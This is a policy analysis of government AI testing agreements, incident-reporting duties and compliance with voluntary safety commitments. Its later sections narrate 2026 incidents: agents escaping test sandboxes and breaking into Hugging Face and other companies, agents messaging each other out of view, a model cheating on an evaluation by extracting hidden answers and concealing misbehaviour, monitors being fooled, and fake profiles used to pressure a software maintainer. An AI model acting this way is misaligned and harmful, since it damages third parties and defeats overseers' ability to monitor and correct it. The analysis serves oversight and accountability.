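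The Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part in an information exchange can trigger a legal duty to report, and it would generally leave near misses to voluntary channels. Its members have an interest in this position because they would have to write the reports. Still, the position is consistent with Wei and Heim's study of nine safety-critical industries, which found that few incident reporting systems try both to learn from accidents and to hold companies accountable for them, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. A drafter who wants notice of incidents should therefore write a separate clause with its own trigger and recipient rather than rely on a paragraph about information sharing.

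### Whether it was right to leave notice out

The argument for leaving incident reporting out of the agreements is that it belongs in law, and that testers work best without it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper that drew on people from industry, academia and civil society, opposed turning the British institute into a regulator because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The paper assigned incident reporting to the AI bill the government was then drafting.

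This division of labour has several advantages. Engineers talk more freely to a tester who can't fine their employer. If the tester might pass evidence to a regulator, the company's lawyers will want to sit in on the calls, and the company may stop taking part. A law also covers developers that haven't signed an agreement, and it can penalise failure to report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a fuller case for legislation. California's law, which has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. The report presents this as a way to gather facts before anyone knows enough to write detailed rules. It also concedes that California must do more to ensure that the government receives enough information on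 serious incidents.

The Tony Blair Institute had left mandatory incident reporting to legislation, but Britain had no statute requiring frontier developers to report AI incidents when it signed its three memoranda, so the requirement was never imposed. Without a right to notice, a tester with access to a system has no assured way to learn of incidents that occur between tests. The AI Security Institute itself describes an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

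OpenAI's experience shows how much can happen between snapshots. Before the Hugging Face breach, its models were already exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their testing environments, and the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). A government evaluator who knew of those early escapes could have tested for that behaviour. The agreements' research purpose is therefore, if anything, a reason to require notice. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, similarly urged the government in 2024 to learn of novel harms "not through the news, but through proven processes of incident reporting". It wanted this information to inform the British institute's risk assessments, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*.

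A notice clause would not have been enough on its own, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that after the breach, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The agreements would also need to require monitoring. But those developers apparently looked because they had heard about OpenAI's case, so earlier notice of one company's escapes might have made the others check sooner.

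The US government moved to correct the omission in October 2026, five months after the CAISI agreements, when the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the force asked Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design the process. That choice keeps the job outside the testing centre, much as the Tony Blair Institute had advised for Britain. However, separate voluntary guidance also gives developers a channel to NIST, CAISI's parent body.

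## When the test takes place and what it misses

The timing of government tests makes them unlikely to find dangerous behaviour reliably before it does harm, so a duty to report incidents matters more. Governments have tended to sign testing agreements after the capability that worries them has appeared. Evaluators then receive each model late in its life cycle, and the risks and thresholds they test against go out of date.

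### Mythos came before the agreements

In the spring of 2026, the main concern was hacking. From 24 February, Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic wrote in the system card, a developer's report on its own tests of a model, that it had withheld a general release largely because of these hacking abilities.

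CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, ten weeks after Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos. By then the White House was considering an order on vetting new models and had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the framework it called for was ready on 3 August, more than five months after Mythos went into internal use. Meta was slower still, and on 24 June the White House was publicly urging it to submit its models, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

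Governments still tested Mythos. Anthropic's agreement with the American institute dates from August 2024, and "government organizations" were among the outside groups that tested the model for the system card. The late signatures mattered for developers that had no agreement yet. If xAI had trained a model equally capable of hacking in March, CAISI would have had no announced agreement under which to request access to it.

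### A window of 30 days

The first draft of Trump's order had a 90-day review window. He scrapped it on 21 May after AI companies and his former AI adviser David Sacks warned that 90 days was too burdensome, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The version he signed allows up to 30 days.

Accounts differ on whether the draft order was mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory review that became voluntary. WIRED also wrote that the draft "would have required" access, but added that officials changed little of substance except the number of days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the two texts "nearly identical". Making a mandatory review voluntary would be a substantial change, so the draft was probably voluntary too.

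The Mythos timeline illustrates the companies' concern. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, after using it internally for only 42 days. A 90-day window would have opened on 7 January, nearly seven weeks before staff had the first internal version, so Anthropic would have had to postpone the launch or hand over a much less finished model. A 30-day window would have opened on 8 March, after 12 days of internal use.

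Other models may spend longer inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that developers use their most advanced models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release. Suppose xAI uses a new model internally for 90 days and gives CAISI a copy for the last 30. The testing window would cover a third of the model's internal use. If the model breaks into another company's computers on day 20, CAISI's evaluators won't receive their copy for another 40 days. With six months of internal use, the window would cover a sixth.

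Those earlier weeks may also be riskier. If, as Nolan suggests, the reported rules limit the developer's staff during the review, the model would do most of its unsupervised work before the government saw it.

### What a launch-ready model leaves out

The administration has reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, so that evaluators don't spend weeks on a version that the developer is about to change. But the versions that cause trouble inside a company may be the ones it has already replaced. According to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the think tank IST, nearly all the severe incidents that Anthropic disclosed involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic considered the final model "greatly improved". A government that tested only the final model would have learned little about the earlier versions that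 had been running on Anthropic's systems.

Earlier testing would not necessarily have caught the problem either. Mythos was the first model for which Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, to check whether the model did what its developer intended. The review found nothing that stopped the rollout. IST notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, while staff were using the model and the company was monitoring it. Anthropic had been most worried about long tasks on live networks, which are hard to reproduce in a short test.

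A developer can also improve a model after evaluators have finished testing it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AISI, reports that the institute received a newer checkpoint of Mythos after its pre-deployment tests. That checkpoint completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. If AISI had stopped after the first round of tests, its results would have understated what the model could do.

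The government can test models before launch, and CAISI has already evaluated unreleased models, perhaps including some that developers never intend to sell. NIST did not disclose how long developers had been using these models before the tests, so readers cannot judge whether the tests came early.

### Who can change the thresholds

Trump's order directs agencies to "develop and maintain" the classified benchmarks, which implies keeping them current, but it sets no review date and specifies no event that would trigger a review. The director of the National Security Agency would decide on any change to the threshold, and developers have no formal role in that decision.

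The administration can also change which kinds of model the framework covers, and in August it considered doing so for open models. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the public still could not tell in mid-October which models were covered.

Developers also revise their own thresholds. Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, in February 2026, the month Mythos went into internal use. A threshold that had concerned AI that automates AI research now focuses on a model's opportunities for sabotage, and Anthropic believes that several of its past models would meet the new version. The new threshold may well be better, but a testing agreement that referred only to "the developer's thresholds" would change whenever the company rewrote those thresholds, without the government's consent.

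Thresholds can also be fixed or relative. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to complete a certain attack, covers more models every month. The AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months, so a skill that only one company's model has today may be widely available within about half a year. Evaluators would soon have more qualifying models than they could test. A relative threshold, such as the framework's reported "state-of-the-art" condition, keeps the number down, but it excludes a model as dangerous as last year's leader because better ones now exist. An agreement could use a fixed threshold to decide which models need safeguards and a relative one to decide which models evaluators test first.

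Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Mythos "saturates" many of Anthropic's most objective tests, meaning it scores so close to the top that the tests can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Anthropic had to rely more on trends and its own staff's impressions, and acknowledged that both are weaker evidence.

### Twenty months in numbers

About 20 months passed between the memoranda of August 2024 and NIST's announcement in May 2026 that CAISI had renegotiated them. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, it doubles five times in 20 months, a 32-fold increase, but grows only about 19% over a 30-day review window. At that rate, a list of risks left unchanged since 2024 would be far more out of date than a month-old test result.

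Four months is a realistic doubling time for one common measure, the time horizon. To calculate a time horizon, evaluators record or estimate how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. UK AISI has published doubling times for this measure, as has the nonprofit evaluator METR in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

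| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 20 months | Growth in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 6-fold | 9% |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 19-fold | 16% |
| METR, mainly software tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 25-fold | 17% |
| METR, mainly software tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 115-fold | 26% |
| AISI's calculation from METR data, models since late 2024, including Mythos | 4 months | 32-fold | 19% |

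The bottom row is the most recent estimate and the only one that takes Mythos into account, so the worked example doesn't change. For cyber tasks alone, the doubling time may now be shorter than 4.7 months, because Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than that trend predicted. UK AISI doesn't yet know whether these results are the start of a new trend or a one-off jump.

A 32-fold increase is roughly a move from tasks that take an expert half an hour to tasks that take 16 hours. It does not mean a model is 32 times as dangerous. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cyber security, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The simulated networks that UK AISI uses for its longer tests have no defenders. The measure doesn't cover biological weapons or show whether a model is inclined to break out of its test environment.

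Time horizons are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, a 24-fold difference equal to about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considers neither number a robust measurement, so an agreement shouldn't base a duty on this score alone.

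The calculation also doesn't show that CAISI's tests fell 32-fold behind, because its evaluators could write harder tests without renegotiating anything. Only what an agreement fixes in writing becomes outdated in this way, and outsiders can't tell how much the agreements fixed without seeing the texts.

### What earlier testing would cost

Evaluators could get access at agreed checkpoints during training, before a company's staff come to depend on the model. Training can continue during the evaluations, so they need not delay anyone. But evaluators have limited capacity. According to METR, one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. If five developers each trained four models a year and submitted three checkpoints of each, CAISI would have to run 60 evaluations a year, compared with the little over 40 it had completed in total by May 2026. Results from early checkpoints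 can also be falsely reassuring, as happened with the two versions of Mythos in Britain.

More handovers create more opportunities for theft. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys (credentials that let a program use a model) and later probed its infrastructure. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Theft of a key to an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off would be much worse.

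Another option is to make internal use the trigger. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model in-house, it should write a report arguing that this is safe. They designed the report to satisfy California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the EU's code of practice, all of which already deal with internal use. After the Hugging Face breach, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the same think tank, IAPS, also recommended governing internal deployment. A written report takes up far less of the testers' time than an evaluation, but it is the developer's own account of the risk, so the testers would have to check it.

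A mandatory test before internal use would be more thorough but would delay work much longer. If xAI's engineers had to wait 30 days for CAISI before they could use each new model, they would lose a month of work that a competitor outside the agreement would not. Anthropic's review of Mythos took only a day, but it missed the worst behaviour. As a compromise, companies could begin internal use after a short check and then give evaluators the monitoring records from the first few weeks. Those records would contain the company's code and research plans, so both sides would have to guard them as carefully as the model.

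A capability, such as finding unknown software flaws unaided, could trigger the test instead. Testers would not have to examine every minor version, but the arrangement would depend on the developer testing early and honestly. Anthropic's experience suggests this is at least possible, since it saw signs during training that Mythos would be unusually capable and arranged the extra review for that reason.

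### Periodic assessments of the whole company

METR thinks that testing tied to a model's release is the wrong approach to some of the most serious risks. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommended more emphasis on earlier testing, forecasting and transparency "instead of more pre-deployment testing". METR tried an alternative in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and private information on how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

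This kind of assessment can answer questions that a test of one model can't. A METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic and managed to disable or fool its existing monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). An evaluator with access only to the model would not have found those weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried to conceal its misbehaviour, and METR points out that a later model that appears to behave better may only have learned to evade monitoring. METR considers this "impossible to validate" in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

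METR has an interest in the argument, since it carries out these assessments and raises money for them. But it also still tests individual models before release, and it calls periodic assessment "much more promising" specifically for risks from misalignment, where the danger can begin inside the developer's own company. Testing just before release still makes sense for misuse by customers, because the final safeguards are in place and outsiders are about to try to get past them.

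Periodic assessments can also miss models that appear between them. METR's first assessment ended on 16 March, and its report came out nine weeks later, on 19 May. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* places the next assessment between August and October. Mythos went from first internal use to announcement in six weeks, so a developer could start using a similar model internally and release it between the two assessments. An assessment triggered by internal use would fill that gap.

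The pilot's terms were also generous to the companies. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could redact or anonymise its private information. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Few people are available to do the work. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, yet Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from inside the organisation that it feels "woefully under-resourced" for all the evaluations that companies and governments request.

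### Renegotiation on a fixed date

The easiest change is to write a review date into the agreement. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind runs for 36 months. At one doubling every four months, the measure would double nine times in that period, growing 512-fold. With a review every six months, it would grow less than threefold between revisions. Reviews need no additional access to models, so they add no security risk, but they take up the time of lawyers and technical staff on both sides twice a year for each developer.

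Every review also gives a company the chance to ask for weaker terms. The parties can limit this by putting the risks, thresholds and test methods in an annex and reopening only the annex. The old annex should stay in force until both sides have signed a new one, so that neither can drop a threshold by letting the review date pass.

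## What makes a company keep a voluntary agreement

Review dates and earlier tests only help if developers keep their agreements, and a developer that breaks one usually faces no legal penalty. If xAI finished a new model and didn't tell CAISI, CAISI could complain, but the agreement would give it no power to fine the company or block the release. If xAI used the model only internally, CAISI might never learn that it existed.

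xAI could also submit a weaker version than the one it meant to sell. Evaluators would struggle to prove bad faith, because developers often keep changing a model until launch. CAISI could test the public version afterwards and compare the scores, but by then customers would be using it. Lying about the version would be more dangerous for xAI than withholding it, since US law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. If xAI described an old checkpoint honestly, it would commit no offence.

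A company that left altogether would lose the evaluators' advice and perhaps some goodwill in Washington. It could probably leave quietly. METR let companies withdraw from its pilot assessment without the public knowing, and the British memoranda do not require anyone to announce a departure.

### The pressures that remain

A company that cared only about money would weigh the cost of keeping a promise against the cost of getting caught breaking it, multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose an early handover would cost xAI $50 million in delayed sales, and exposure for skipping it would cost $400 million in lost business. xAI would then keep the agreement only if it thought the chance of exposure was above one in eight. Bad publicity, lost contracts and lawsuits add to the cost of exposure but do little to raise the chance of it, which depends on how much outsiders can see.

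Publicity is a poor way to enforce a secret agreement. A journalist who suspects that a company has ignored the White House's unpublished framework cannot check the company's conduct against the text. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

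Government contracts give officials more leverage than they used to. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026 and now seek defence work. A company that wants such contracts has a reason to stay on good terms with the government's testers. But a government that relies on a company's models may hesitate to punish it. Britain gave up its leverage from contracts when it promised in writing that its memoranda would not affect procurement.

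The harshest pressure so far came from export controls, which took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 and were not part of any testing agreement. Forlini reports that officials then worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The export controls may have encouraged this cooperation. However, Anthropic already had a testing agreement when the controls took effect, so other developers could equally conclude that cooperating offers little protection.

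The threat of legislation was part of the agreement from the beginning. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the commitments, states that companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. That threat is now weak at the federal level. Duball reports that Trump still opposes legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive".

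State lawmakers are more credible because they have already passed frontier AI laws with penalties for failing to report. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lead sponsors of three such laws called recent cases of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies "a warning shot".

Investors have so far put little visible pressure on companies to keep voluntary agreements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus that also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI said it would delay its own share offering until it could make confident safety decisions, while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A prospectus does add one constraint,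 since shareholders can sue over misleading statements in it. Victims can also sue, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. But victims' suits depend on harm, so a company that skipped a government test without hurting anyone would have little to fear from them.

Consumer-protection law could make some public promises enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises a safety measure it doesn't use may be deceiving its customers. State attorneys general enforce similar laws. A testing agreement is a difficult case, because the company makes its promise to a government and customers may never have read it. The FTC also may not be eager to bring such a case. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA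 but not the FTC, as Duball noted.

### How companies kept the commitments of 2023 and 2024

The most systematic check of compliance covers the 2023 White House commitments. Researchers wrote a rubric for each of the eight commitments and scored the signatories on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which joined after the original fifteen companies, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher.

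On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks, so most of the promises were feasible. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17%, and eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company with excellent security may say nothing about it to avoid helping attackers, and would score zero, while a company that described controls its engineers ignore would score well. Also, the commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any released by mid-2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A signatory that never built such a model could score badly without having broken those promises.

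The commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because each company agreed to publish a policy on severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted sixteen original signatories and four later ones. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

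The count doesn't measure whether the policies are good or whether the companies follow them. Other parts of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) are hard to score because signatories promised to give the work "sufficient resources" and to be "appropriately transparent" without any measure of either.

Since then the record has become more uneven. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute moved Meta from sixth place to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI's failing grade came about seven months after METR had counted it among the companies with a published policy. The index's expert reviewers judge safety in general, so the grade does not prove that xAI broke a particular promise, but it is a reason not to treat publishing a policy as complying with it.

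Some companies also report on their own compliance. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* explains, by topic, how the company believes it meets its promises. This saves outsiders a lot of searching, but Anthropic chooses the evidence. Much of that evidence concerns the company's own policies, which it can rewrite, as it did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

### The White House accord of September 2026

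The commitment that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is an attempt to add outside checks. The names "Joint Commitment" and "White House Accord" almost certainly refer to this one document. Duball's account of the commitment and Mascellino's (2026) account of the accord, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, give the same date, six signatories and four points. They also share a line on hacking, although Duball quotes it as barring models from accessing systems "in intended ways", presumably a slip for "unintended". Trump published one page of text and one of signatures, which explains why reporters disagree about the length.

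The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Layer of control | What the companies agreed to | Date set in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum is |
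| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | 31 December 2026 | The team's independence from product managers |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 | Qualifications, scope and conflicts of interest |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What anyone outside the company learns |

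Nobody can judge compliance before the first of these dates has passed. Even then, a company could comply with the whole accord without telling any outsider except its auditor about an incident. If xAI's in-house model broke into another company's computers, the internal team and the auditor would report to xAI's board committee. The committee would have to make sure the problem was fixed, but nothing in the four layers would require it to tell the victim or CAISI.

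Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcement and the accord created no new regulatory requirements, so in practice a company that broke it would lose face if anyone found out. Trump also told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into these models, even though the plan relies on outside auditors. At the same event, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks, in Basu's account, treated the matter as settled.

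The accord still has some value. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain unanswered. The accord should also leave a paper trail. Once a company has a named auditor and a committee that receives its reports, a court or regulator can ask what the directors knew.

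The audits are the weakest part of the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could audit controls that it helped a developer design, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai recommends that auditors disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is plain from the accord's four points.

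The Paris Call deals more directly with incidents, since it supports shared alerts about serious ones. But it sets no deadline for these alerts and doesn't say who should receive them, so no one could easily tell whether signatories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were keeping it. To accuse OpenAI of breaking it, an observer would have to learn of an incident independently, find out whom OpenAI had told, and argue that it had told too few people or told them too late. Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call.

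### Outside evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given evaluators access under published terms that are more specific than the accord's. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights. In mid-November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

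METR's terms at Anthropic look stronger. An agreed scope limits in advance what evaluators can examine, while someone with an employee's access can follow an unexpected lead. "Confidential information" could cover most of what happens inside an AI company, so OpenAI's right to redact may be much broader than Anthropic's. A company that can only request a delay has less power than one with a right to delay, but an evaluator that hopes for a second contract may find the request awkward to refuse. Results matter most while the company is still using the model, so a long delay could do almost as much damage as a veto. An agreement should cap delays, perhaps at 30 days, and require evaluators to mark every redaction.

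OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage that four organisations with different methods are less likely to miss the same problem. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because Anthropic invited METR and can send it away, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

### A checklist for judging compliance

An official, auditor or journalist can use the checks below on any of these agreements, though some of the checks require access to company records. A single warning sign may have an innocent explanation, such as a late change to a model. Several at once would justify a formal question to the company, and a refusal to answer would be another warning sign.

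| What to check | Evidence that the company is keeping the agreement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The evaluators' log matches a dated list of all models released or in internal use | Evaluators learn of a model from the press |
| Version | The tested and released files have the same digital fingerprint, or the company explains the changes | The public version scores far higher than the tested one |
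| Timing | Evaluators get the model on the agreed date with enough time to finish | Handovers keep moving closer to launch |
| Repairs | Each serious finding has a responsible person, a deadline and a repeat test | The company closes findings without a new test |
| Independence | The auditor's name, scope and commercial ties are public | The auditor helped to design the controls it assesses |
| Publication | Reports appear on schedule with every redaction marked | Reports arrive late, or stop, without explanation |
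| Incidents | Evaluators hear of incidents and near misses from the company | Officials hear first from a victim or a reporter |
| Changes | The company announces new terms, with reasons, before they apply | The company weakens a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it |

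## The incidents of 2026 and who was told about them

The public learned of two of the main AI incidents of 2026 from a victim and a news agency before the developer said anything. In most of the other cases, a developer found the incident in its own records weeks or months later and told people who had not noticed it. Four dates in each case matter for a reporting duty: when the event occurred, when somebody detected it, when the victim or an authority was told, and when the public found out.

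### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into part of it to look for the answers to an in-house hacking test they were taking. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August dates the first warning sign to 8 May, when an agent with no internet access attacked an internal software service while trying to get online. A few days later, agents in separate runs began leaving messages for one another. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden connections. In early July the managers in charge of incidents still did not understand how important the messages were.

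Monitoring tools flagged problems twice before the break-in. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a hacking test, and the people on call decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the internal service, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, and the next day OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. The tests resumed on 7 July. Companies have long told software makers about flaws, which may explain why JFrog heard so quickly, but they had no similar custom of telling outsiders when a company's agents had broken through its controls.

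Hugging Face detected the July intrusion with its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack run entirely by AI agents. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event.

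OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July. It credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the warning signs of the previous two months, which became public in August. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, plus a few accounts in other tests. It was still notifying the services' owners. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, Reuters reported the same day that the agents had compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a New York technology company. They had first run code on that customer's system on 9 July, 19 days earlier.

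OpenAI described a second escape that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The company said on 20 July that a pre-release model had got out of its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused that model.

### What other developers found when they looked

Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. On 27 July it told its testing contractor, Irregular, and tried to notify the victims. It told the public on 30 July.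 It reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. The third had still not heard when Anthropic published, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*.

Only six of the runs, about one in 23,500, led to a break-in, but some did real damage. In four of them, a model attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its production data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

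In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic's staff found a batch that the earlier search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it in September, after notifying everyone affected. It also widened the search to about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found no other case as serious.

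In September Anthropic also corrected its July account, which had described the breaches as closer to operational failures than to model failures because the models had been told they had no internet access and appeared to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. After more tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It acknowledged that it had made such strong claims too early because it wanted to disclose quickly. A short deadline for the first notice therefore works best if the company must also send a fuller report later.

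Other developers disclosed incidents in early August. Gravestein, who writes a newsletter on AI, dates Meta's disclosure to 6 August and one by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to 7 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Meta said its model had hacked a real-world system during pre-release testing.

### A government test that reached real people

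The next case occurred during a July evaluation run by UK AISI, the British government's own testers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to a letter that US Representative Greg Casar's office sent Anthropic about its incidents, in the worst case an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. It created fake online profiles and used them to pressure the person overseeing the project.

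UK AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, at most five weeks after it happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, whereas in Anthropic's own breaches the company had believed that its models had none. A British incident clause would most naturally have developers report to UK AISI, so it should also require the institute to tell developers and victims about accidents in its own tests.

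### A German website, visa forms and a police tip

In May, OpenAI's agents took over a German website, in an incident that Infosecurity Magazine describes as involving a wiki. The public found out in September, when Reuters reported it, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI then confirmed the incident, more than three months after it happened. By that time, the company had already published its long technical report on the Hugging Face breach.

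Two of Anthropic's later cases involved public bodies. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) dates the first of the 20 visa applications on the State Department's website to May and the other 19 to August. Anthropic discovered them in late September, told the department on 8 October and published a report the next day. The report did not go into detail about the federal agency, and a State Department official provided the number of applications. The department had processed none of them, and the official said the model had not hacked any of the department's systems. If Anthropic had noticed the first application in May, it could have fixed the problem before the other 19.

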